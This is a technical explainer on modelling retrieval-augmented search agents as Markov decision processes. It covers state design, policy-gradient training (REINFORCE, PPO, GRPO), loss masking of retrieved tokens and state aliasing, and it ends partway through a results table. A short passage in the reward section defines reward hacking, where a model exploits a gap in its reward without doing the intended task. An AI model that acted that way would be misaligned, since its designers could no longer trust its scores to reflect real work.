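# Retrieval-and-generation pipelines as Markov decision processes: assumptions, benefits and misspecified rewards

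## Search agents and decision processes: the basic concepts

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents that a search system fetches from an outside collection, such as an encyclopedia, a company's files or the open web. Without these documents, the model has only its parametric knowledge, which is what it can state from its trained weights. Those weights stay fixed after training, so they contain nothing about later events. On obscure subjects, a model relying on them often writes fluent but false statements.

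In its simplest form, RAG follows a fixed sequence of retrieving once and then answering. A retriever ranks documents by their closeness to the user's question, measured either by shared words or by the distance between numerical vectors that represent meaning. The program copies the best few passages into the model's input next to the question, and the model writes its answer from both. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a systematisation of the literature, attribute the failures of this design to retrieving before any reasoning, which means a model that receives the wrong passages cannot request others. Irrelevant passages can also do harm by lengthening the input, because language models tend to overlook useful text in the middle of a long input.

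Some questions, which researchers call multi-hop, cannot be answered with a single search. One example is "In which town was the director of this film born?" The passage that names the town is probably in a biography, and it may not mention the film. A person would look up the film to find the director's name and then search for that name, so they can't write the second query until they have seen the first result.

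A search agent works in a loop. The model writes its reasoning and then either a query or a final answer. If it writes a query, the surrounding program runs the search and appends the results to the text, and the model continues. The loop ends when the model answers or reaches a fixed limit on steps. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on this procedure.

A search agent is a language model that decides when to search, what to search for and when to answer. Liang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning RAG via System 1 or System 2*, distinguish agentic workflows, where the model determines when and what to retrieve, from predefined ones, where rules written in advance control the retrieval. A rule might trigger a search whenever the model's confidence drops below a threshold, and some early systems searched again after generating a set amount of text. A search agent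 can over-search, which means searching for information the model already has, or under-search, which means failing to search for information it lacks.

Developers can ask for good search behaviour in the prompt, or they can fine-tune the model on recorded examples of it. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* that both methods largely fix the behaviour in advance. Prompted workflows adapt poorly to new tasks, good examples are expensive to collect, and imitation doesn't show the model which of its searches led to a right answer. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own attempts and makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. This requires a formal description of the model's choices and their consequences.

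### A running example

Suppose a question needs two facts. The model gets each fact right with probability 0.6 from memory and 0.9 if it searches for that fact first. The final answer is right only if both facts are.

| Searches | Probability of a right answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |

The multiplication assumes that errors in the two facts are independent and that the agent uses its second search on the second fact. The numbers are invented, but as in real multi-hop questions, a correct fact is more useful when the other is likely to be correct too. This is why the first search adds 0.18 to the accuracy and the second adds 0.27.

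### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent that makes a sequence of choices in an environment that responds to each one. Formally, it is a tuple $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$.

- $S$ is the set of states. In the running example, a state can record which of the two facts the agent has looked up.
- $A$ is the set of actions: here, look up the first fact, look up the second, or answer.
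- $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the transition probability, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $R(s, a)$ is the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, then answering after two searches has an expected reward of 0.81.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

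The agent's rule of conduct is its policy, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$: the probability of each action in each state. For a search agent the policy is the language model, and $\theta$ stands for its weights. One full run from question to final answer is a trajectory. *InfoFlow* (2025), a paper on training search agents, writes it as the question, then actions alternating with the information that each retrieves, then a last action that contains the answer. The probability of a trajectory $\tau$ is a product,

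$$p_\theta(\tau) = p_0(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where $p_0$ gives the chance of each starting state. The agent controls the factors $\pi_\theta$ and the environment, including the search engine, controls the factors $P$. Training depends on this split.

The return is the discounted sum of rewards from step $t$ onwards,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

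A discount factor below 1 favours reaching a reward in fewer steps. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. Training from human feedback usually uses no discounting ($\gamma = 1$) because it treats the whole reply as a single action, according to another textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The choice of $\gamma$ matters more for a search agent, which acts several times. With $\gamma = 0.9$ per step, the two-search policy of the running example is initially worth about 0.66 instead of 0.81, while an immediate answer is still worth 0.36. Discounting therefore already penalises searching mildly. The figures below use $\gamma = 1$.

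The state value $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return for an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. For example, if an agent has looked up one fact and now tosses a fair coin between answering (expected return 0.54) and searching again (0.81), its state value is the average, 0.675. The advantage of an action is its expected return minus the state value, so searching again has an advantage of 0.135 and answering at once has one of −0.135. The training methods described below all make actions with positive advantage more likely.

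What makes the process a Markov process is the assumption that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action:

$$P(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t) = P(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t).$$

Whether this Markov property holds depends on what the designer puts into the state. Suppose that the state in the running example recorded only the number of searches. After two searches, the agent would answer correctly with probability 0.81 if it had searched for different facts, but with probability 0.54 if it had searched twice for the same fact and the repetition had added nothing. The recorded state is identical in both cases, so the chance of a correct answer still depends on the history and the property fails. *Reinforcement Learning* mentions a general remedy in a footnote, which is to enlarge the state until it contains the entire past. *R²-Searcher* (Zhang, Qian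 and colleagues, 2026) does this by defining the state of a search agent as all the text accumulated so far.

Often the agent cannot see the full state, even if it remembers its entire past. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) covers this case by adding two parts, which *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) writes as $O$ and $Z$, the set of possible observations and the probability of each observation given the hidden state. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which the observation is the state. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a maze in which an agent that sees a door may be in any of many locations, each requiring a different move. This problem, in which situations that require different actions look the same, is called state aliasing. An ideal agent would keep a belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden states given everything it has seen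 and done, and update it by Bayes' rule after each observation. The belief state contains all that an optimal policy needs, but exact computation is infeasible for problems of realistic size. In RAG, the hidden state includes anything in the collection that the agent has not yet retrieved, so Mishra and colleagues describe agentic RAG as a POMDP in which the agent's working memory stands in for the belief state.

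### How training changes the policy

Search agents mostly learn by policy-gradient methods, which adjust the weights $\theta$ directly in the direction that raises the expected return. The oldest of the three that matter here is REINFORCE. The agent runs a trajectory, the trainer computes the return that followed each action, and the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_t G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

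where $\eta$ is the step size and the gradient term points in the direction that makes action $a_t$ more likely. A high return therefore strengthens the actions that preceded it. The transition probabilities drop out of the gradient because they do not contain $\theta$, so the trainer never has to differentiate through the search engine. The weakness of REINFORCE is noise. In the running example an agent that answers from memory is right 36 per cent of the time, and each such success strengthens the decision not to search. Over many trajectories the better policy still wins, since it succeeds more often. Subtracting a baseline from $G_t$, for instance the state value, cuts the noise and leaves the average update unchanged.

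Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses a second model, the critic, to predict the state value, which serves as the baseline. In language-model training, the critic estimates a value at each token (a word or piece of a word), and the trainer combines these estimates with the rewards to get an advantage $A_t$. PPO also limits how far one batch of trajectories can move the policy. It maximises the smaller of $\rho_t A_t$ and $\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t$, where $\rho_t$ is the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. Once an action with positive advantage has become more likely by the factor $1+\varepsilon$, raising its probability further does not increase the objective. Trainers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that a small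 weight on this penalty lets the optimiser change the model more to increase reward. The critic adds substantially to the memory and compute needed, since it is typically about as large as the policy model, as *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out. It is also hard to train well when only the last token of a reply receives a reward.

*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to do away with the critic. For each question the model produces a group of $G$ outputs, 64 in the original experiments, and the other members of the group supply the baseline. If the outputs earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of output $i$ is

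$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

When the reward covers only the final result, every token of the output gets the same advantage. The objective still uses PPO's clipped ratio. In the running example, if a group of eight trajectories has five right (reward 1) and three wrong (reward 0), the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.484, so each right trajectory has an advantage of about +0.77 and each wrong one about −1.29. A trajectory in which the agent guessed both facts correctly gets the same +0.77 as one in which it looked them up.

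If all eight trajectories are right, or all wrong, every difference from the mean is zero, and the question gives no information about which trajectory was better. The estimate's denominator is also zero, which is why *OR Else* (2026), a paper on the policy objective, includes a small positive constant to prevent division by zero. The group also contains only trajectories the model produces. If the model never searches, no trajectory contains a search, so GRPO cannot learn that two searches would raise accuracy from 0.36 to 0.81. The reward in that case is sound and the right policy maximises it, but training does not reach that policy. Flaws in the update rule can also keep training from reaching the right policy. *OR Else* cites later work that found an optimisation bias towards longer responses and proposed a corrected objective.

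### Answer scores and rewards

Where does the reward come from? For factual questions it usually starts from a comparison with a reference answer. Exact match (EM) is 1 if the agent's answer is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise, generally after the scoring program has removed differences of capitals, punctuation and articles. Jin and colleagues used it as their entire reward. The F1 score gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of the words in the agent's answer that also occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, and

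$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

with a score of 0 when no word matches. If the reference is "Marie Curie" and the agent answers "Marie Skłodowska Curie", exact match is 0. Precision is 2/3 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.8. The usual question sets are HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue for multi-hop questions and Natural Questions for general ones.

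A reward computed only from the final answer, like either of these scores, is an outcome reward. A process reward scores intermediate steps, such as a query, a citation or a piece of reasoning. GRPO can use both kinds. In the process version that *DeepSeekMath* describes, a separate model scores each step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its step and all later steps. Designers of search agents may also subtract a cost penalty, which is a deduction for searches, tokens or time. Lin and colleagues list task success, process quality and resource costs among the things a search agent's reward can cover. A single reward may combine several such terms in a weighted sum, with weights that the designer has to choose.

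Reward misspecification is a gap between what the reward measures and what the designer wants, and reward hacking is using that gap to gain reward without doing the intended task. Whether a reward is misspecified depends on the designer's purpose. In the running example, a reward of 1 for a right answer suits a designer who cares only about accuracy, but not one who wants every fact to come from a document, because a lucky guess gets the same reward.

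## How a pipeline is written as states, actions and transitions

Before choosing a reward, a designer has to decide which part of the pipeline is the agent and how much of its output counts as one action. The agent is usually the language model, but it can also be the retriever or the reranker, which sorts and filters the retrieved documents before the language model reads them. Everything else becomes the environment, and the transition probabilities describe its behaviour.

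In an early case, the agent was a separate planning program. Pouplin, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Augmented Thought Process for Private Data Handling in Healthcare*, wanted a language model to answer questions about medical records without being trained on them, so they left its weights unchanged. Their state consists of the question, every "thought" (a short piece of text from the model) produced so far, and the actions that led to those thoughts. An action selects some of these thoughts, some documents, or both. The model uses the selection to write a new thought, which is added to the state. The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many branches and spends more effort on those that score well. Pouplin and colleagues also describe older methods in the same terms, using "horizon" for the largest number of actions in a trajectory. A language model on its own has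 no actions, so its horizon is 0. Ordinary RAG has a horizon of 1 because its only action is to choose a document.

In the running example, let the question be the one about the film, so that the two facts are the director's name and birthplace. Suppose the retriever finds the right passage with probability 0.75 and the model always reads it correctly. Otherwise the model falls back on memory, which is right with probability 0.6. A search then gives the right fact with probability 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.9, as before. The formulations differ in which of these probabilities they treat as part of the agent.

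### Whole decisions as actions

Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *DeepRAG*, have the language model break a question into sub-questions and choose for each one whether to search. The state after $t$ sub-questions is

$$s_t = [x, (q_1, r_1), \dots, (q_t, r_t)],$$

where $x$ is the original question, $q_i$ is a sub-question, and $r_i$ is its intermediate answer along with any documents retrieved for it. An action is a pair $a_{t+1} = (\sigma_{t+1}, \delta_{t+1})$. The component $\sigma$ is either "continue" or "terminate", and $\delta$ is either "retrieve" or "parametric", meaning an answer from memory. After "terminate" the model writes the final answer and the process ends. After "continue" it writes the next sub-question, fetches documents if $\delta$ requires them, and writes an intermediate answer. The sub-question and its answer then join the state.

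For the film question, the process starts at $[x]$. The agent chooses (continue, retrieve), the model generates a sub-question about who directed the film, and the resulting name is added to the state. The agent chooses (continue, retrieve) again, and the model generates a sub-question about where that person was born. The third action is "terminate". Varying $\delta$ over the two sub-questions gives four possible runs, with success probabilities of 0.36, 0.54, 0.54 and 0.81.

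The agent chooses very little in this formulation, which counts the sub-questions, the intermediate answers and the final answer as part of the transition. The probabilities 0.6 and 0.9 are therefore both properties of the environment, even though the same language model writes this text and chooses the actions.

The definition also has a timing problem. The agent must choose $\delta$, whether to search, in state $s_t$, but the sub-question that $\delta$ concerns does not exist until the agent has chosen to continue. Without the sub-question, it is hard to judge whether a search is needed. The training procedure avoids this by showing the model the new sub-question first. A stricter definition would split the choices to continue and to search into two successive actions and add the sub-question to the state between them.

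Guan and colleagues use the decision process to construct training examples. Their program tries both values of $\delta$ at each sub-question, which produces a binary tree with up to $2^n$ paths for $n$ sub-questions. It explores paths with fewer retrievals first and keeps the first one that reaches the reference answer, in line with a reward that penalizes retrieval. The model then learns to imitate that path, including its sub-questions and intermediate answers, so this stage also trains the model to produce text that the formal definition assigns to the environment. A later stage trains only the choice of $\delta$. Each value corresponds to a specific opening phrase: one introduces an intermediate answer and the other announces a search of Wikipedia. The model receives the state and the sub-question, and a preference loss raises the probability of the better opening relative to the worse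 one.

The content of the query can also be part of the action. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Supervising the search process produces reliable and generalizable information-seeking agents*, do this in a framework called RAG-Gym. Their state is

$$s_t = (Q, H_t), \qquad H_t = \{(q_1, D_1), \dots, (q_{t-1}, D_{t-1})\},$$

where $Q$ is the question and $D_i$ is the set of documents that query $q_i$ returned. The history $H_1$ is empty. An action is either a complete query or a complete final answer. A query goes to the retrieval function, which returns 32 documents in their experiments, and the query and documents join the history. An answer ends the episode. Xiong and colleagues call these "macro-actions" because each consists of many tokens, and they contrast their formulation with the usual view of generation, token by token.

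The film question again takes three actions if the agent searches for both facts: a query about the film, a query about the director, and an answer. A badly worded query is now the agent's mistake. The retriever's success rate of 0.75 is still part of the environment, but reading the passages and recalling facts from memory now happen inside the answer action, which makes the 0.6 a property of the policy. Relying on memory is no longer a separate action. An agent that remembers the director's name skips the first query, and its trajectory looks the same as that of an agent that guessed the name.

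The paper's general account of the state includes the agent's accumulated reasoning, but the formal definition above contains only queries and documents. Two runs that retrieved the same documents but drew different conclusions from them would be in different states under the general account and in the same state under the formal definition.

### Single tokens as actions

A decision process can treat each token that a language model produces as one action. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) define such a process in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* for an agent that searches the live web. The action space is the model's vocabulary. A state is a sequence of at most $H$ tokens, and one extra state marks the end of an episode. The initial state contains the instructions, a description of the tools and the user's question.

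Most transitions only append the chosen token to the sequence. When the model emits its end-of-sequence token, the program decodes everything the model has written in the current turn and checks its form. If the text contains reasoning followed by a valid tool call, the program runs the tool and appends the result, so the state grows by many tokens in one step. If it contains reasoning followed by an answer, the episode ends and the answer receives its reward. In every other case, such as a malformed call or a sequence that has reached its maximum length, the episode ends with a reward of 0. The experiments set $H$ at about 32,000 tokens, the model's context limit, and allowed ten turns.

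The environment in this setup contains another language model. One of the two tools sends queries to Google and returns links with short descriptions. The other takes a link and a question, fetches the page, and has a small commercial model answer the question from the page's content. The agent receives only this answer, not the page. If the small model answers incorrectly from the director's biography, the error reaches the agent as a tool result, and training the agent cannot correct the small model.

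How do these token-level actions relate to the macro-actions of RAG-Gym? If an action $a$ consists of the tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, its probability is the product of the token probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(w_j \mid s, w_1, \dots, w_{j-1}).$$

Both formulations thus give a trajectory the same probability, provided the macro-action includes the reasoning the model wrote before its query. If the action is only the query, its probability is a sum over every piece of reasoning that could have led to it, which is impractical to compute.

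The size of a step still affects training. If each token counts as an action, and the agent writes 60 tokens for each of its two searches and 40 for its answer, the film question takes 160 actions instead of three. A discount factor of 0.9 per decision gave the two-search policy a value of about 0.66, but the same factor per token would multiply the reward on the last token by $0.9^{159}$, or about $5 \times 10^{-8}$. A discount factor has no meaning until the designer fixes the length of a step. Wan and colleagues avoid the problem by adding up rewards without discounting.

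Smaller steps let a critic assign credit more finely. For the agent that tossed a coin between answering and searching again, the second search had an advantage of 0.135. If a single token decides between the two, a perfect critic gives that token the whole advantage and gives the rest of the query zero, provided the other tokens don't change the chance of success. In a real trajectory, the reasoning before the query may already have determined the choice, and the advantage then belongs to an earlier token. GRPO with an outcome reward gives all of these tokens the same advantage.

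PPO's limit on policy change also works differently for tokens than for whole actions. If an update makes each token of a 60-token query 1 per cent more likely, every token stays well within a clipping range of 20 per cent, but the query as a whole becomes $1.01^{60} \approx 1.82$ times as likely. With clipping applied to the whole query, the objective would have stopped rewarding the increase much earlier.

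### Search-R1's loop and the loss mask

Search-R1's loop of reasoning, searching and answering works at the token level, though Jin and colleagues do not set out a full decision process. The model is instructed to put its reasoning, queries and answer between different pairs of markers so that the program can recognise them. After each query, the program adds the retrieved passages (three in the main experiments) inside another pair of markers.

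If the model stops without completing a query or an answer, the program appends a sentence telling it that the action was incorrect and asking it to rethink. The attempt counts towards a fixed limit on actions. Wan and colleagues end a training episode with no reward after the same mistake, but let the agent recover from errors at test time. An agent that often makes formatting errors would therefore face quite different decision processes under the two rules, even with the same questions, tools and reward for answers.

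The finished text of a run mixes tokens that the model generated with tokens that the search engine supplied. When the trainer computes the loss, it has to treat them differently. Jin and colleagues define an indicator $I(y_t)$ that is 1 if the model generated token $y_t$ and 0 if the token was retrieved. The PPO objective then averages over generated tokens only,

$$\frac{1}{\sum_t I(y_t)} \sum_{t:\, I(y_t)=1} \min\bigl(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\bigr),$$

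with $\rho_t$ and $A_t$ as defined earlier. They apply the same mask to the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The retrieved passages remain in the input, so the model still reads them and its later tokens still depend on them. The mask only prevents the trainer from adjusting the probability that the model would have written those passages itself.

Jin and colleagues mask retrieved tokens for practical reasons, since optimising them can have unintended effects on learning and masking them makes training more stable. The decision process gives a more exact reason, which is that retrieved text belongs to the environment factors $P$, and these drop out of the policy gradient. Without a mask, the update gains terms of the form $A_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid \dots)$ for tokens that the model never chose. These terms would teach the model to write the retrieved encyclopedia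 passages after a successful run and not to write them after a failed one, even when the passages were accurate and the model had misread them.

These extra terms could easily outnumber the proper ones. If each search in the film example returns 500 tokens, the full text has 1,160 tokens, of which the model wrote 160. About 86 per cent of the terms in an unmasked loss would then come from the search engine's output. When Jin and colleagues compared the two versions on one model with seven billion parameters, the masked version did better on all seven question sets, with an average exact match of 0.431 against 0.343. That fits the explanation above, though final scores can't show which of the unwanted effects made the unmasked version worse.

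The same precaution is useful outside reinforcement learning. Guan and colleagues leave retrieved documents out of the loss when training their model to imitate recorded paths, to keep it from learning irrelevant or noisy text.

### What "deterministic" means

Some papers describe the transitions of a search agent as deterministic, which is puzzling when the agent cannot know what a search will return. Zhang and colleagues, in *R²-Searcher*, are an example. Their actions are thinking, issuing a query and giving the answer, and they limit a run to $L$ steps. After an action $a_t$ the search tool returns an observation $o_{t+1}$, and the next state is

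$$s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t, o_{t+1}).$$

They call the transition deterministic because this step only joins pieces of text together. Given the observation, there is exactly one possible next state.

A transition probability, however, depends on the state and the action alone, without the observation. Let $E(o \mid s_t, a_t)$ be the probability that the tool returns $o$. The next state contains the observation word for word, so

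$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = E(o_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The process is deterministic in the ordinary sense only if the tool always gives the same result for the same call. This is true of a retriever that takes the top three passages from a fixed copy of Wikipedia, but not of the live web, where pages and rankings change. A tool that contains a language model may also return different wording each time. Wan and colleagues therefore describe their environment as stochastic.

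With a fixed collection, a particular query about the director either always finds the biography or never does, so the retriever's success rate of 0.75 is an average over many questions and wordings. This repeatability helps training with GRPO because two trajectories in a group that send the same queries receive the same documents, and any difference in reward comes from what the model wrote. On the live web, part of the difference may come from variation in the search engine's results. Even when the collection is fixed, the agent doesn't know what is in it until it searches.

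### The retriever as agent

The language model can also be part of the environment. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning for History-Aware Dense Retriever in RAG* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) presents HARR, a method that trains only the retriever. A retriever takes much less compute to train than a large language model, and this approach also works when the developer has no access to the language model's weights. The paper's experiments use the trained Search-R1 model, which was the agent in Jin and colleagues' work, as one of the language models in the environment.

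At step $t$ the language model has issued a sub-query $q_t$, and the state is $s_t = (\mathcal{H}_{t-1}, q_t)$. The history $\mathcal{H}_{t-1}$ contains the original question and, for each earlier sub-query, the model's short summary of what it found. The history is there to prevent state aliasing, since the same sub-query can come up in different situations. The action $a_t = D_t$ is an ordered list of $k$ documents. The language model then produces the next state in two moves: it writes a summary $o_t$ of the documents, and it writes the next sub-query. The transition probability is the product of the probabilities of these two pieces of text,

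$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = \pi_{\mathrm{LLM}}(o_t \mid q_t, D_t)\; \pi_{\mathrm{LLM}}(q_{t+1} \mid \mathcal{H}_t).$$

For the film question, the retriever acts twice, once for each sub-query. It does not control whether the language model searches, what query it sends or when it stops. Training the retriever can therefore raise only the 0.75. If that figure rises to 0.9, the chance of getting a fact right after a search becomes 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96, and the final answer is right with probability 0.92. But if the language model stops after one search, that probability is only 0.96 × 0.6 = 0.58.

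The number of possible actions is very large. A collection $\mathcal{D}$ offers

$$|\mathcal{A}| = \frac{|\mathcal{D}|!}{(|\mathcal{D}|-k)!}$$

ordered lists of $k$ documents, so a collection of a million documents has about $10^{18}$ lists of three. Order counts because a language model may respond differently to the same documents in a different sequence.

An ordinary retriever scores every document and returns the $k$ highest. Zhang, Qin and colleagues had to replace this rule because policy-gradient training learns by comparing alternatives, and a fixed rule produces none. Eight trajectories that reach the same state would all receive the same list. Their rewards might still differ because the language model's wording varies, but those differences would not show which documents to prefer. The rule also provides no useful gradient, because a slight change in the scores leaves the list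 unchanged until two documents swap places.

HARR therefore draws the list at random, with better-scoring documents more likely to come first. It uses the Plackett–Luce model, a standard description of random rankings. The retriever draws the first document with a probability that depends on its score, removes it from the pool, draws the second from what remains, and continues until it has $k$ documents. The probability of choosing document $d$ from the remaining set $\mathcal{C}$ is

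$$\frac{\exp(f_\theta(s_t, d)/\alpha)}{\sum_{d' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp(f_\theta(s_t, d')/\alpha)},$$

where $f_\theta$ is the similarity between the state and the document, and $\alpha$ is a temperature. A low temperature keeps the choice close to the ordinary ranking. The probability of the whole list is the product of the $k$ factors.

Suppose only three documents are available, with scores of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, and $\alpha$ is 0.05, as in the experiments. Their probabilities of being drawn first are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. For lists of two, the ordinary ranking (best document, then second best) has a probability of 0.67 × 0.73 ≈ 0.49, and the reverse order has a probability of about 0.22. The other four possible lists account for the rest. If the third document contains the director's name, some trajectories will include it and receive a higher reward, and GRPO will raise that document's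 score for similar states.

Calculating these probabilities over a whole collection would take too much computation, so HARR approximates by sampling only from the 30 documents with the highest scores. This reduces the number of possible ordered lists of three to 30 × 29 × 28 = 24,360. HARR also freezes the part of the retriever that turns documents into vectors and trains only the part that encodes the state, so that it doesn't have to recompute every document's vector after each update.

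The restriction to 30 candidates limits exploration as top-$k$ retrieval did, but less severely. If the director's biography ranks 31st, no trajectory in the group can contain it. It can enter the pool later if training on other examples moves the state's encoding closer to the biography's. If the retriever still doesn't find it, training has failed to reach the optimum, since a retriever that returned the biography would earn a higher reward.

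### The reranker as agent

*DynamicRAG* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) keeps the retriever fixed and treats the reranker as the agent. The reranker receives the documents retrieved for the question and decides which to pass on, in what order and how many. Four retrieved documents already give 4 + 12 + 24 + 24 = 64 possible ordered lists of one to four documents. The environment is the generator, the language model that writes the answer. Most rerankers pass on a fixed number of documents, but *DynamicRAG* lets the number vary because a short list may omit something necessary, while a long one brings in irrelevant text.

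Suppose that for the film question the retriever has found the film's page, the director's biography and two irrelevant pages. A good reranker sends only the first two to the generator. If the retriever missed the biography, the reranker's best action is to send only the film's page. The generator then has to supply the birthplace from memory, which gives a success probability of 0.6. The reranker cannot issue a second query with the director's name, because its action space contains no queries.

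Sun and colleagues describe this task as a POMDP, but they leave out explicit observations because their reward covers the complete episode and not individual steps. Their definition therefore lacks the observations and observation probabilities that distinguish a POMDP from an MDP. It has a policy that produces a sequence of actions, each depending on the task and the earlier actions, followed by a single reward. The natural reading is that each action adds a document to the list or ends the list. One could equally treat the complete list as one action, which would make the horizon 1 and the problem a contextual bandit.

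They also call the transition function deterministic, which is accurate here because adding a document to a list has only one possible result. The generator does not run until the list is complete, so any randomness in its wording affects the reward but not the transitions. In HARR, the language model writes between retrievals, so its randomness also affects the transitions.

The reranker first learns to imitate an expert model's choices. It then samples several lists for each question, the generator answers from each list, and a scoring function rates the answers. The trainer keeps only the best- and worst-scoring lists and applies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred output relative to a rejected one. GRPO would instead use all the sampled lists.

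Sun and colleagues also train the generator, alternating between it and the reranker, so the reranker's environment changes during training. A list that suited the generator at one stage may be too long or too short for a later version, and the preferences learned from the earlier version may be out of date.

The table compares the formulations. Any count for the film question in the last column is for a pipeline that looks up both facts.

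| Source | Agent | State | Action | Source of the next state | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pouplin and colleagues | Planning program | Question, thoughts and earlier actions | A combination of thoughts and documents | Frozen language model writes a new thought | Fixed maximum $T$ |
| Guan and colleagues | Language model, for the two binary choices | Question, sub-questions and their answers | Continue or terminate; retrieve or use memory | Language model writes text, with retrieved documents if requested | Sub-questions plus one (3) |
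| Xiong and colleagues | Language model | Question, queries and documents | A whole query or answer | Retriever | Queries plus one (3) |
| Wan and colleagues | Language model | All tokens so far | One token | The token itself, or a tool result | About 32,000 tokens and 10 turns (160 tokens written) |
| Zhang and colleagues, *R²-Searcher* | Language model | All tokens so far | Thinking, a query or an answer | Search tool's output, appended | Fixed maximum $L$ |
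| Zhang, Qin and colleagues | Retriever | Question, earlier findings and present sub-query | An ordered list of $k$ documents | Language model writes a summary and the next sub-query | Number of sub-queries (2) |
| Sun and colleagues | Reranker | Question, retrieved documents and choices so far | The next document, or stopping | The list grows by one | One list |

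## What the Markov assumption requires and what it costs

Every designer has to decide how much of the past the state should contain. Wan and colleagues put every token of a run into the state, while HARR, a retriever-training method by Zhang, Qin and colleagues, keeps only a short summary of each earlier search.

If the state is the whole history, the Markov property holds almost by construction. A rule that ends the episode after ten turns does not violate it, because the turns can be counted from the text. The property can still fail if the text outgrows the context window and the program drops the beginning, or if the search engine changes during training.

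A state that consists of the full text hardly ever recurs. In the running example, a state that records only which facts the agent has looked up has four values: neither, the first, the second, or both. Every trajectory passes through some of these, so what the agent learns from one trajectory applies directly to the next. If the state is instead the text, and the model has 20 equally likely wordings for each piece of reasoning and 20 for each query, then after two searches 20⁴ = 160,000 different texts correspond to the single value "both". Eight trajectories for the same question will almost never arrive at the same text, so learning depends on the network responding similarly to similar texts.

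Some training methods try to recover the lost comparisons. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, tested one called GiGPO, which finds steps in different trajectories whose states have similar text and compares the actions taken there. Across five combinations of model and tool-call format, GiGPO's average exact match was higher than that of training on the outcome reward alone in two cases and lower in three. One weakness of matching by similarity is that two transcripts may differ only in the director's name and still need different queries next.

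A full history also fills the context window. At the 560 tokens per search assumed earlier, a window of 32,000 tokens has room for about 57 searches, and far fewer if each search returns a long web page. According to *IterResearch* (Chen, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), the model has less and less room to reason on long tasks, which leads to premature conclusions, and irrelevant results and early mistakes stay in the input for the rest of the run.

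*From Causal Graphs to Markovian States* (Xu, Maasch and Gan, 2026) gives two conditions, for reinforcement learning in general, that a shortened state must meet. It must have the Markov property, and the best action given the shortened state must also be the best action given the full history. A later example shows a state that meets the first condition but not the second.

### State aliasing

Suppose the retriever is the agent, it returns one document at a time, and its state is the present sub-query alone. The sub-query "Where was he born?" comes up equally often after two histories. In one, the language model has just learned that director A made the film, and in the other that director B did. If the retriever returns A's biography with probability $p$ and B's with probability $1-p$, it succeeds with probability

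$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

No choice of $p$ does better, and returning any other document does worse. A retriever that also receives the history can return the right biography every time.

More training doesn't help, because the policy is already the best that this state allows. With GRPO, a group of trajectories about A's film gives A's biography a positive advantage and raises $p$. A group about B's film lowers $p$ again, and on average the two updates cancel. The reward is sound. The problem is the state, which lacks the Markov property because returning A's biography earns 1 after one history and 0 after the other.

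Returning several documents reduces the problem. If there are two possible directors, a list of three documents can include both biographies, so the ambiguity does no harm. With 30 equally likely directors, the list includes the right biography one time in ten. The language model can also remove the ambiguity by writing the director's name into the query.

Zhang, Qin and colleagues tested what the history in HARR's state contributes, separately from reinforcement learning. They used an untuned language model as the searcher and retrievers with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. The figures are exact-match percentages.

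| Retriever | HotpotQA, 4B | Natural Questions, 4B | HotpotQA, 0.6B | Natural Questions, 0.6B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, sub-query only | 31.28 | 32.82 | 28.74 | 30.10 | 30.73 |
| Original, with history | 31.42 | 32.98 | 27.52 | 29.80 | 30.43 |
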